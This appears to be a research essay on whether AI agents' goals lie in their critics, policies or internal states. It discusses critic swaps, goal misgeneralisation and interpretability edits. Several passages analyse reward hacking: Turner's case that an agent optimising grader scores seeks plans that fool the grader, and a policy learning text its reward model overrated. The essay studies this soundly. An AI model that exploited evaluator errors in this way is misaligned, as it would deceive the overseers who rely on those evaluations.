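A switch to 408 once it scores higher isn't conclusive either, since a system that pursued only high scores would also switch. A better test would let an agent decide whether to use the calculator before its answer is scored. Apart from the time it takes, checking can't hurt an agent that pursues the right answer, but an agent that pursues a high score has a reason to skip the check if it expects the result to lower the score. Best-of-n can't be tested this way because it never chooses what evidence to collect.

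The cautious selection rules are harder to classify. Maximin search chooses a more varied pair over a higher-scoring one, so it isn't simply pursuing the PRM's score. But it still maximises a number, the score minus a penalty, and it will do so even if its estimate of the errors is wrong. Its designers allowed for critics making mistakes in general, but the system has no way to find out that the critic has made one about a particular answer.

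### Turner's case against optimising evaluations

Alex Turner argues that developers shouldn't build an agent that aims to find plans an evaluator rates highly. Suppose they want diamonds, and train an actor to propose plans that a grader expects to produce many of them. If the training works as intended, the actor aims for high grades, and a plan that fools the grader achieves that aim as well as one that makes diamonds. The better the actor is at searching, the more likely it is to find a plan that fools the grader. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

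Turner illustrates the difference with two children. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about plans that his mother would judge to be hard work. The second child has a reason to look for ways to deceive her. In Turner's terms, his search is directed against the evaluation, whereas the first child's values direct his search. The first child can also misjudge a plan, but he has no reason to look for misjudgments, and he has a reason to drop a line of thought if he notices that it is likely to mislead him.

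Turner objects to only some uses of an evaluator. His objection doesn't cover a person who thinks of three plans and picks the one that feels best, because that person uses a grade to choose without trying to find whatever plan would feel best of all. It also doesn't cover graders that developers use only in training.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepts that an agent which searches a large space of plans will tend to find its evaluator's errors. He doubts that giving the agent values of its own avoids the problem. The mother might raise a child who values difficult work for its own sake and takes harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Similarly, developers who reward an agent for diamonds might accidentally reward it for pictures of diamonds too, and a capable agent would then produce pictures. On this view, both designs fail if the target is slightly wrong and the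 search is strong, and which is safer depends on how large the errors are in practice. The evaluator also doesn't have to be perfect, as long as its remaining errors are too hard for the agent to exploit.

Turner answers that values can be imperfect without disaster. Two students may care in slightly different proportions about grades and learning, and both will do well at school. But a single plan that a grader badly overrates can be disastrous if the agent searches widely enough to find it. Shah replies that imperfect values avoid disaster only when the imperfections are small, because an agent that values pictures of diamonds will pursue them with all its ability. Another participant in the debate agrees with Turner that an agent that wants high grades from a grader has a motive to manipulate the grader, even when training has gone exactly as planned. Shah responds that if everything had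 gone to plan, the grader would have no errors to exploit.

Another objection is that some agents may have no alternative to relying on a learned estimate. If nobody can demonstrate the task and the real outcome arrives too late to learn from, an agent that plans has to judge its plans by such an estimate. MuZero has to do this whenever it searches.

The over-optimisation results support Turner's claim that strong selection finds an evaluator's errors, but they don't require an actor that wants high scores. In best-of-n, the policy writes its answers without regard to the verifier, and the ones that mislead the verifier turn up by chance. With eight samples, the whole system is close to Turner's person with three plans. With 60,000, it searches much more thoroughly for high scores, although no part of it is trying to deceive anyone. The policy that DeepSeek trained against a process reward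 model comes closer to what Turner fears, because it learned to write the kind of text the reward model overrated.

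## Does replacing the critic replace the goal, and is the critic part of the agent?

A faulty critic misdirects a system by accident, but an experimenter can also change a system's rewards or evaluations deliberately to see whether its choices change. Psychologists use an experiment of this kind, called outcome devaluation, to test whether an animal is acting for the sake of an outcome.

### Making the food worthless

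*Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes the usual stages of a devaluation experiment. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then devalues the pellets, either by feeding the rat until it is full or by pairing the food with a drug that makes it ill. Finally, the rat is given the lever again, but pressing it no longer produces food, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing leads to something it no longer wants. If it presses less than rats whose food kept its value, the difference must come from what it learned before the test.

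Rats with moderate training usually press less, but rats with extensive training often keep pressing. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a version in which mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a nutritional drink. Before one test, they could drink that flavour for 45 minutes, and before another test they could drink a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for.

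*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) gives two criteria for goal-directed action. The action has to reflect knowledge of what it leads to, and the animal has to want that outcome at the time. A habit is an action taken because past rewards reinforced it, whether or not the animal still wants the outcome.

Daw and colleagues mapped this contrast onto reinforcement learning. A model-based system searches forward from the lever to the pellets and uses their current value, so it adapts at once. A model-free system looks up a value it stored when the rat was hungry, and only new experience changes that value. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain runs both systems and follows the one whose estimates are less uncertain. The mapping has some support in people. In two experiments, *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* found that people who relied more on model-based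 learning during training were more sensitive to devaluation afterwards, but it found no separate link between model-free learning and that sensitivity.

Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, found the same mapping in a textbook and asked in a post, *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, whether it captures what his field means by a goal. He compares two noughts-and-crosses players that always make the same moves as each other. One searches using the rules and the other looks up each move in a table, and only the first seems to have a goal. A commenter objected that AlphaZero without its search still seems fairly goal-directed, and preferred to think of goal-directedness as a spectrum.

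### Habits that involve no values

In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues reject the mapping of habits to model-free learning. They think habits may involve no values at all. On their account, the habit system strengthens whatever action the animal often takes in a situation, whether or not it led to reward. Model-free and model-based learning both predict reward, so they place both on the goal-directed side.

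In their simulation, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is. After 1,000 trials, the two swap. The value-based system soon learns to prefer B, but the habit system continues to favour A until the value-based system has made the agent choose B for long enough. A value-based system can therefore pass a behaviour on to the habit system, although the habit system never learns the behaviour's value.

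Recent experiments fit this account. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) reanalysed seven data sets from 594 people who had learned by trial and error which response went with each picture. When people had six pictures to remember, they mostly stopped avoiding their earlier mistakes. A combination of working memory and a habit process that ignores outcomes explained this better than standard reinforcement learning did. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a dopamine signal in mice that reinforces repeated actions regardless of reward. In the paper's model, this signal can't by itself teach an animal to seek reward, but it can stabilise behaviour that a reward-based system has learned.

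AlphaZero's policy prior learns in a similar way, because it copies the search's visit shares whether the program won or lost the game.

A robot that reads stored values is harder to classify. Daw and colleagues would class its behaviour as habitual, because stored values don't respond to devaluation. Miller and colleagues would call it value-based, and so closer to goal-directed control. They disagree about which change matters. Devaluing the outcome distinguishes a full search from the other designs, whereas overwriting a stored value distinguishes a bare policy from designs that read values.

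### An empty corridor

To apply devaluation to the robot at the junction, suppose someone removes the reward at the end of the right corridor and updates any model the robot has, but doesn't let it make new trips. The bare actor and the robot that reads stored values both still turn right, as they did when the reward only shrank.

For a robot that searches, the result depends on how far ahead it searches. The robot in this table simulates some steps into each corridor and uses stored values for the rest.

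| Steps simulated after the turn | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81, stored | 1.31, stored | Right |
| 1 | 0.81, stored | 1.31, stored | Right |
| 2 | 0.81, from the reward | 1.31, stored | Right |
| 3 | 0.81, from the reward | 1.31, stored | Right |
| 4 | 0.81, from the reward | 0, from the missing reward | Left |

Even an agent with a model therefore relies on values learned while the reward was still there, unless its search reaches the place where the reward used to be. Miller and colleagues mention a theory that people also plan this way, searching to a certain depth and then using a habitual value.

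A robot that can simulate only three actions at a time would turn right and take one step down the corridor before finding that nothing is at the end. Daw and colleagues describe a similar inconsistency in animals, which sometimes perform the first action in a sequence but omit the second when they no longer want the reward. They attribute this to competition between the two systems rather than to a short search.

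The robot with stored values will eventually adapt if it can make new trips. If each update corrects the whole error, the loss moves back one step per trip, so the robot walks down the empty corridor five times and turns left on the sixth. The bare actor has no values to correct, so it will keep turning right unless someone trains it again.

### Telling AlphaZero to lose

Suppose an engineer wants a trained AlphaZero to lose at chess. The engineer could first change the terminal score so that the simulator counts a checkmate as −1 for the player who delivers it, but the critic would still give high values to positions that used to lead to wins.

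In a simplified example, the program searches one move ahead and can deliver checkmate (A), keep an overwhelming position (B) or give away its queen (C). The critic values the position after B at 0.95 and the one after C at −0.6.

| What the engineer reverses | A | B | C | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.95 | −0.6 | A |
| The terminal score | −1 | 0.95 | −0.6 | B |
| The learned value | 1 | −0.95 | 0.6 | A |
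| Both | −1 | −0.95 | 0.6 | C |

If an engineer reverses only the terminal score, the program builds a winning position and then avoids finishing the game. If the engineer reverses only the learned value, the program throws away pieces from the start but still delivers checkmate if its search finds one. Neither program consistently tries to win or to lose. To make it consistently try to lose, the engineer has to reverse both, or leave both alone and make the search select low numbers instead of high ones.

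The policy prior still proposes winning moves, and how much this matters depends on the position. An untried move starts with a Q of 0. If k is 1 and every sensible move has a reversed value of −0.1, the search will try a blunder with a prior of 0.001 after about 80 simulations. Once the program is losing, its sensible moves might have a reversed value of 0.5, and the search would then need about 250,000 simulations before it tried another blunder with the same prior. So the program can start losing with the old prior, but it will be slow to finish. To fix this, the engineer would have to retrain the prior or make it more even.

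Reversing the critic's sign doesn't produce a good critic for the new game either, because the critic learned from games in which both players tried to win. If both players try to be checkmated, each has to force a reluctant opponent to deliver checkmate, and a queen is useful for that. A program using the reversed critic would give its queen away. That is reasonable against an opponent who is trying to win, but the search should then select low scores only on the program's own turns, so that it still models the opponent that way.

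MuZero's search never uses the official result, so in a board game the engineer would have to reverse the learned value instead. That would redirect the whole search, though the old prior would still determine which moves it examines first. Replacing the critic therefore comes closer to replacing the goal in MuZero than in AlphaZero, whose search also uses the official result.

### New scorers for an old language model

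Researchers have carried out real swaps with language models. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, froze a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and trained separate value functions to guide it. The system chooses the next token with probability proportional to

p × e^(λV)

where p is the frozen model's probability for the token, V is the value after adding it, and λ sets how strongly the critic counts. With λ at 0, the model writes as it did before. The formula gives the best compromise between raising the value and staying close to the original model, much like the compromise behind AlphaZero's visit counts.

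Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and λ is 3. A critic that assigns a value of 1 to the first word and 0 to the second raises the first word's probability to over 99%. With the same model, a critic that assigns the opposite values raises the second word's probability to 69%.

Mudgal and colleagues trained critics for the length of a reply, for its helpfulness and harmlessness, and for the quality of a summary. In one version of their method, the critic chooses among blocks of text, as in value-guided search. When the length critic chose among six blocks at a time, the replies were about as long as the longest of 50 complete replies. Using the critic for helpfulness and harmlessness increased how often judges preferred the replies to the original model's, but it also made the replies longer. Without retraining anything, the researchers then subtracted some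 of the length critic's score from that critic's score while the model was writing. Replies returned to their normal length but lost some helpfulness and harmlessness.

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, use almost the same formula. They note that critics can be added together because the expected total of two rewards is the sum of their expected values. They combined three separately trained critics, each for a different quality of a summary, and improved all three qualities at once. Changing the critic's strength made replies steadily shorter in one test and steadily more formal in another.

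They also applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they could not modify. The task was to search for homes by issuing commands to software. OpenAI's interface returned the five most probable next tokens, and a critic with 1 billion parameters adjusted the choice among them.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 alone | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 17.4% | 27.9% |
| Instructions and one worked example | 62.8% | 84.5% |

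These figures also show how much the critic depends on the policy. The worked example, which changed what GPT-3.5 proposed, helped far more than the critic did on its own. A critic can't select a token that the interface doesn't return. Even without that restriction, the second word in the example would reach only 2% if the model had given it a probability of 0.001. A higher λ would raise that figure but also increase the effect of the critic's errors, which can be large. Mudgal and colleagues' critic for helpfulness and harmlessness agreed with people about which of two replies was better only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

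Most of these critics rewarded something the model already did some of the time, such as writing a longer reply or a correct command. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a new critic can make a fixed policy favor some of its usual behaviors over others, but weaker evidence that it could make a policy do something it was trained not to do.

### Robots with interchangeable critics

In robotics, researchers have also kept the critic and replaced the policy. In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) trained one critic on about 175,000 demonstrations of robots following instructions, treating the last three steps of each as success. They attached it to five existing policies without changing them. At each step, the policy proposes several movements, the critic scores them, and the robot usually makes one of the highest-scoring. All five policies improved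 across a set of 12 tasks, and the paper reports an 82% improvement on real robots.

The critic seems to have improved how well the robot did its task more than it changed which task the robot pursued. One of the policies, Octo, already reached for the right object, but it gripped badly, dropped things too early or held on too long. The critic also receives the same instruction as the policy. If the instruction changes from "put the mushroom on the cloth" to "put the mushroom in the pot", the robot pursues something else even though neither network has changed. It would be revealing to give the policy the cloth instruction and the critic the pot instruction. The robot would presumably choose whichever of its movements towards the cloth the critic rated most useful for reaching the pot, though that movement might not help much.

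*VaDar* (2026) has a cleaner design for comparing critics. A frozen policy proposes 1, 4, 16 or 64 sequences of eight actions, and the robot performs the one the critic scores highest. With only one proposal, the critic has no effect on what the robot does, so the baseline is the same for every critic. One critic scores progress on the task as a whole. The other scores progress towards each subgoal and adds up the scores, using weights that depend on which subgoals the robot has completed. Changing the weights would change what the robot works on next without altering the policy or the critic's network.

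A critic can also adjust a movement while the policy is still forming it. In *Guided Action Flow* (2026), a frozen policy computes each movement in several steps, and at each step the critic shifts the result in the direction that raises its estimated value. The robot can then make a movement that the policy would not have proposed on its own. But the corrections are local, so they are better suited to improving a grip than to sending the arm somewhere else.

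### Drawing a line around the agent

Operators often own the verifier and can remove it at any time. GPT-3.5, for instance, belonged to OpenAI, while the critic belonged to academic researchers. One could call the critic's target the agent's goal, treat the critic as a filter on the output of an agent with different goals or none, or attribute the goal to the policy and critic together.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can settle such a question without first making some choices. They start from a common definition of agency with four conditions, and argue that each condition depends on a choice by the observer.

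- An agent has a boundary. Someone using a stick to feel their way could count the stick as part of themselves or as part of their surroundings. For a program that learns with a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers.
- An agent is the source of its actions. Whether an analysis finds an agent can depend on which variables it includes. In best-of-n, an analysis of who wrote the words finds only the policy, but an analysis of why the user received those words finds the verifier too.
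- An agent has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C fits the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. Ruling these out takes some further principle, such as asking whether the goal is useful for explaining what the system does.
- An agent adapts. A fixed policy responds differently to different situations, but it always responds the same way to the same one. Whether that counts as adapting depends on which changes the observer has decided to count.

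Abel and colleagues call a set of these choices a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition for later work. They also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples support. The stick example shows that there is more than one reasonable boundary, but some boundaries are better than others for a given question. They suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a good way to choose.

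By that standard, the agent's boundary should depend on what we want to predict. We have to include the critic to predict which commands the home-search system will issue after someone replaces the critic, but we should leave it out to predict what GPT-3.5 will write for another customer who doesn't use it. Who owns the critic doesn't affect either prediction, but it does affect who can change the system and who should answer for what it does.

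The word "filter" suits some critics better than others. Best-of-n sampling can return an answer at most n times as often as the policy writes it. If the policy writes an answer 1% of the time, a verifier choosing among four samples can return it at most about 4% of the time, so most of the behaviour still comes from the policy. With 1,000 samples, the same verifier could return that answer almost every time.

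Whether the critic is part of the agent also depends on when it acts. A verifier that scores finished answers doesn't affect how they were written. KARL's value model chooses among the agent's proposals at every turn, so each choice affects what the agent proposes next. This makes it difficult to describe the agent's path through a search without including the value model, even though Databricks can switch it off.

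### One network or two

A separate critic makes these experiments easy to interpret. When Mudgal and colleagues replaced the critic, the frozen model's probabilities all stayed the same. Critics trained with the smallest PaLM 2 model also worked well on two larger ones without retraining, which suggests that what they had learned was not tied to one policy.

AlphaZero's policy and critic share most of a network. So do the parts that generate and score text in DIRECTOR, an earlier language system that Mudgal and colleagues describe, where sharing makes scoring faster. Overwriting such a network's value output doesn't change the policy, but retraining the critic changes the shared layers, which may change what the policy proposes. If the program then behaves differently, we can't tell how much of the change came from the new values.

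Sharing weights with the policy doesn't determine whether a critic affects a choice, though it might make the critic seem more fully part of the agent. AlphaZero's value and policy outputs come from the same network, but the value output has no effect when the policy plays without search. A separate critic running on another company's computer can change almost every word a language model writes.

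An engineer could avoid the retraining problem by freezing AlphaZero's shared layers and training only a new value output for the losing game. The policy would stay the same, but the new critic would have to evaluate positions using features the network learned in order to win.

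## Does an agent without a runtime critic lack an encoded goal?

The bare actor at the junction turns right without consulting any value, and it keeps turning right after someone removes the reward. But it turns right because training rewarded that turn, and some philosophers think such a history is enough for it to have a goal. A larger policy network may also contain plans or evaluations that its developers never labelled.

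### A goal that comes from training

Butlin holds that a system has a goal, and so counts as an agent, if it responds selectively to its inputs as a result of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. A process is sensitive to instrumental value if it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

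AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fails the second condition. The labels it outputs don't affect which picture it sees next, so it can't learn to give one answer in order to reach a better position later. Even very simple forms of reinforcement learning meet this condition. In one of Butlin's examples, the system records how much reward followed each action and favours the actions with the highest average reward, without representing where any action leads. The bare actor learned in a similar way.

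On Butlin's account, discarding the critic after training doesn't remove the goal. Engineers often freeze a system after training, and Butlin thinks it is still an agent because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. He thinks this history matters as well as what happens at the moment of choice. AlexNet and DQN both do little reasoning at that moment, yet they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

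Suppose an engineer records which way the bare actor turns at every junction and trains a second network to copy those turns from labelled examples. The two networks could behave identically, but Butlin would say that only the original has a goal. Similarly, he thinks a perfect replica of a person that formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent. Nobody could detect such a goal by examining the network, so we can't use his account to determine whether anything inside the network encodes it.

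Sometimes an agent has a goal only because it has a critic. The programming agent described earlier had a policy that learned by imitating recorded attempts, so on Butlin's account the policy alone has no goal. Adding a critic that learned to predict later success would presumably give the whole system one.

Butlin does not claim that a frozen policy has a goal in mind, or that its behaviour is goal-directed in the psychologists' sense.

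### What forward search adds

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which search forward with a model can also act for reasons. As Dung explains the argument in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, such a system chooses using its representations of which states follow from its actions and how valuable those states are. It therefore acts on facts that count in favour of the action, given its goals. The robot that simulates the maze represents the fact that the right corridor ends in a reward of 2, which is a reason to turn right. The robot with stored values has only the number 1.31, which doesn't represent what lies in the corridor.

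Dung thinks this sets the bar for acting on reasons too low. Some brain processes calculate the outcomes of movements, but the person can't notice or question these calculations, and we don't usually call them the person's reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. The beliefs must combine with different motives and change in response to new evidence. Dung leaves open whether there are other ways to qualify.

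Dung prefers to describe agency by degrees, along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, planning, and acting for reasons. A system is minimally goal-directed if it seeks out certain states in many situations and attributing a goal to it helps predict what it does. A higher level requires goal-directed control, which outcome devaluation tests for. Dung counts any learned sensitivity to instrumental value as minimal planning, so most systems trained by reinforcement learning plan at least minimally.

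The table applies these views to the three robots, assuming that all of them learned to find rewards across a large maze.

| | Bare actor | Reads stored values | Searches with a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a goal (Butlin) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acts for reasons (Butlin) | No | No | Yes |
| Minimally goal-directed (Dung) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goal-directed control (Dung) | No | No | Yes |
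| Acts for reasons (Dung) | No | No | Probably not |

The robot with stored values consults a critic each time it chooses an action, but it gets the same verdict as the bare actor in every row. Beyond the basic level, Butlin and Dung care about whether the system has a model.

### Intent without a model

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that an agent can have intent without a model. This matters because the law often defines wrongs such as fraud partly by intent. The paper uses the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition, that a person acts with the intention of producing an outcome if they want it, believe their action might produce it, and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't mention planning. A reward for the outcome could count as wanting it, and training makes the actions that led to it more likely,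 which could count as acting on a belief. Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch "belief" too far.

They also consider a test based on failure: people intend an effect if they would see the action as a failure without it. For an agent with a value function, they suggest looking for disappointment. Suppose the robot with stored values walks to the end of the empty corridor. It values the last step at 2 and receives 0, so the reward is 2 less than it predicted. The bare actor makes no such prediction, because only its discarded critic could have supplied one.

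Ashton and Franklin conclude that a model-free agent has intent only when we consider it together with its training environment. That helps explain why the bare actor turns right. But it may not settle which aim the agent has, because several aims can fit the same training environment equally well.

### When the actor and the critic disagree

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created this ambiguity in CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. Placing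 the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it.

Langosco and colleagues tried to find out what such an agent pursues by examining its critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. So the critic had also failed to learn that the coin mattered, and seemed to assign high value to being at the wall.

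They then let the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time. If the actor had learned the same target as the critic, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In a typical run, the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall and fell as the agent continued to the right. The actor seems to have learned to move right, while the critic learned to expect reward near the wall.

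The critic and the policy were trained together and shared a network except for its final layers. But the critic was trained to predict future reward and the policy to choose actions, so they could still differ. No training level had any space beyond the wall, so training didn't correct a difference that appeared only there.

If the agent had looked ahead and used its critic to choose, it would presumably have stopped at the wall. The same training could therefore produce one system that stops and another that doesn't, and neither would be pursuing the coin. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor could go wrong even if the critic had learned the true value function. A discarded critic is weak evidence of what the actor pursues, so it makes more sense to study the actor.

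### Redirecting a maze network

Researchers often use a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read a particular fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. For example, the AIC controller described earlier learned to predict values that had no effect on its behaviour after training. To find out whether a state steers an agent, an experimenter has to change that state and watch what the agent does.

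Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did this with another of Langosco and colleagues' agents. In training, the agent had learned to reach cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Across about 5,000 mazes, three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was nearby.

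The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out like a rough map of the maze. The researchers found 11 channels in which the activations were high where the cheese was. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze, and checked whether this changed the agent's most likely move at the point where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The move changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place, so the channels seem to carry mostly, but not only, the position of the cheese.

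The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and averaged the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to each target square. On small mazes this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target.

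Mini and colleagues describe the channels as goal representations. The channels do steer the agent, but they may represent the cheese's location rather than the goal of reaching it. Editing them may make the agent act as if the cheese were somewhere else without changing whatever makes it go to cheese, just as moving a shop's "bread" sign can send a customer to the wrong shelf without changing what the customer wants.

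Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers recorded the difference in the agent's activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, then subtracted this difference from its activations while it was choosing. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese and often behaved as if it couldn't see the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect, though one might have expected it to make the cheese more attractive.

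### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* studies an agent that plays Sokoban on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes and four targets. The agent has no explicit model of the game, but its network repeats its internal computation three times before each move. The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Probes that used the agent's activations did far better than probes that used the board. The predictions also improved when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, which suggests it was using the time to refine a plan.

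To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels that it could solve by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, it took the short route. The researchers then added the pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to those at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when the added patterns came from untrained probes.

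| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Same, untrained probes | Route of a box | Same, untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the plans steer the agent. But in every successful case the agent still put all the boxes on their targets. The edits changed how it solved the puzzle but not what it was trying to achieve, so they located a plan rather than a goal. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it comes mostly from examples in which the agent seems to drop a route that won't work.

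*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines how a network with the same architecture builds its plans. It identifies 59 channels that represent future movements. For example, a high activation at one square might mean that a box there will move right. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the channels for box and agent movements made the agent take a different action 88.1% of the time.

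The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, negative activations spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another path replace it. The network therefore evaluates paths in a limited way, by whether they are blocked, although nobody trained those activations to do this. Unlike a critic's values, the activations don't estimate a return.

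The connections that extend a path also represent how a move changes a position, which is part of what a model of the game would contain. So an agent trained without a model may still have one when it acts. If Butlin's condition for acting on reasons is that an agent searches with a model, this agent may partly meet it. If we had looked only at its design, we would have grouped it with the bare actor.

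Taufeeque and colleagues also found channels that mainly mark the positions of the targets. These are a more natural place to look for a goal than the path channels, since the agent builds its paths towards the targets. But as with the cheese, editing these channels to move a target might only change where the agent takes the target to be.

### Expected success in language models

Language models also carry information about how well they are doing. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a method that estimates value from a model's internal states. A test on new prompts compared these estimates with the average success of eight attempts at each prompt. States from the model's reasoning were the best single predictor, and answer length was a worse predictor than any of the internal signals. This shows that an estimate of success can be decoded from the model's states, but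 it doesn't show that the model uses that estimate.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identified "value neurons" with a probe trained to predict reward, then set the top 1% of them in one layer to zero. The model got worse at reasoning but was largely unaffected at recalling facts. The neurons therefore seem to matter for reasoning, but damaging a part can make a system less capable without changing what it aims for.

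Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, raised and lowered a value-like state in Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They first used 300 artificial conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and is told only whether it succeeded. In the first paragraph after the model had worked out the rule, they compared the activations before and after the dash. They averaged the difference across conversations to get a direction in the model's activations, which they call the value axis.

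The axis distinguished text before and after the key word or mark almost perfectly on 25 new rules. Position could explain some of this, because text after the key word or mark also comes later in the paragraph. The results on other tasks are more convincing. On competition mathematics problems, activity along the axis was higher when the model wrote that its answer was correct, and fell sharply just before it wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. On 225 programming problems, activity was generally higher for correct code than for versions the researchers had corrupted.

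When the researchers pushed the activations up the axis, the model became more confident that its answers were right, changed course less often and wrote fewer comments in its code. Pushing them down had the opposite effects. So this state affects whether the model persists with what it is doing, as well as tracking how things are going.

Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word when choosing from a list. After training, the preferred word had the highest value of the options in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. But raising the value of an option in the user's list didn't make the model choose it more often. They think the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course rather than how desirable the word is.

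That is an important difference from the robot's stored values, which change its choice when someone overwrites them. The value axis is more like AlphaGo Zero's threshold for resigning, which doesn't affect which move the program chooses. The state can also mislead the model. When the researchers asked copies of the model to use their preferred word in variable names, the copies wrote code with fewer comments, as if the word made the solution more likely to be right.

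### Looking for an evaluation that nobody labelled

Engineers know where to find a runtime critic's output, but in a policy without a critic, someone has to search for the relevant state and can miss it. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that track the cheese, but the agent followed the real cheese better than it followed their edits to those channels. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of their network's 96 channels. Failing to find an evaluation in a much larger language model would therefore be weak evidence that the model has none.

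Finding one wouldn't settle the matter either. In the experiments above, researchers changed where an agent went, which route it took and how readily it changed course. None of these edits clearly gave the agent a new goal, but replacing a critic doesn't always do that either. A tiny network that has only faced one junction may have learned only to turn right. If a large policy has no separate critic, we can conclude only that its developers didn't attach one.
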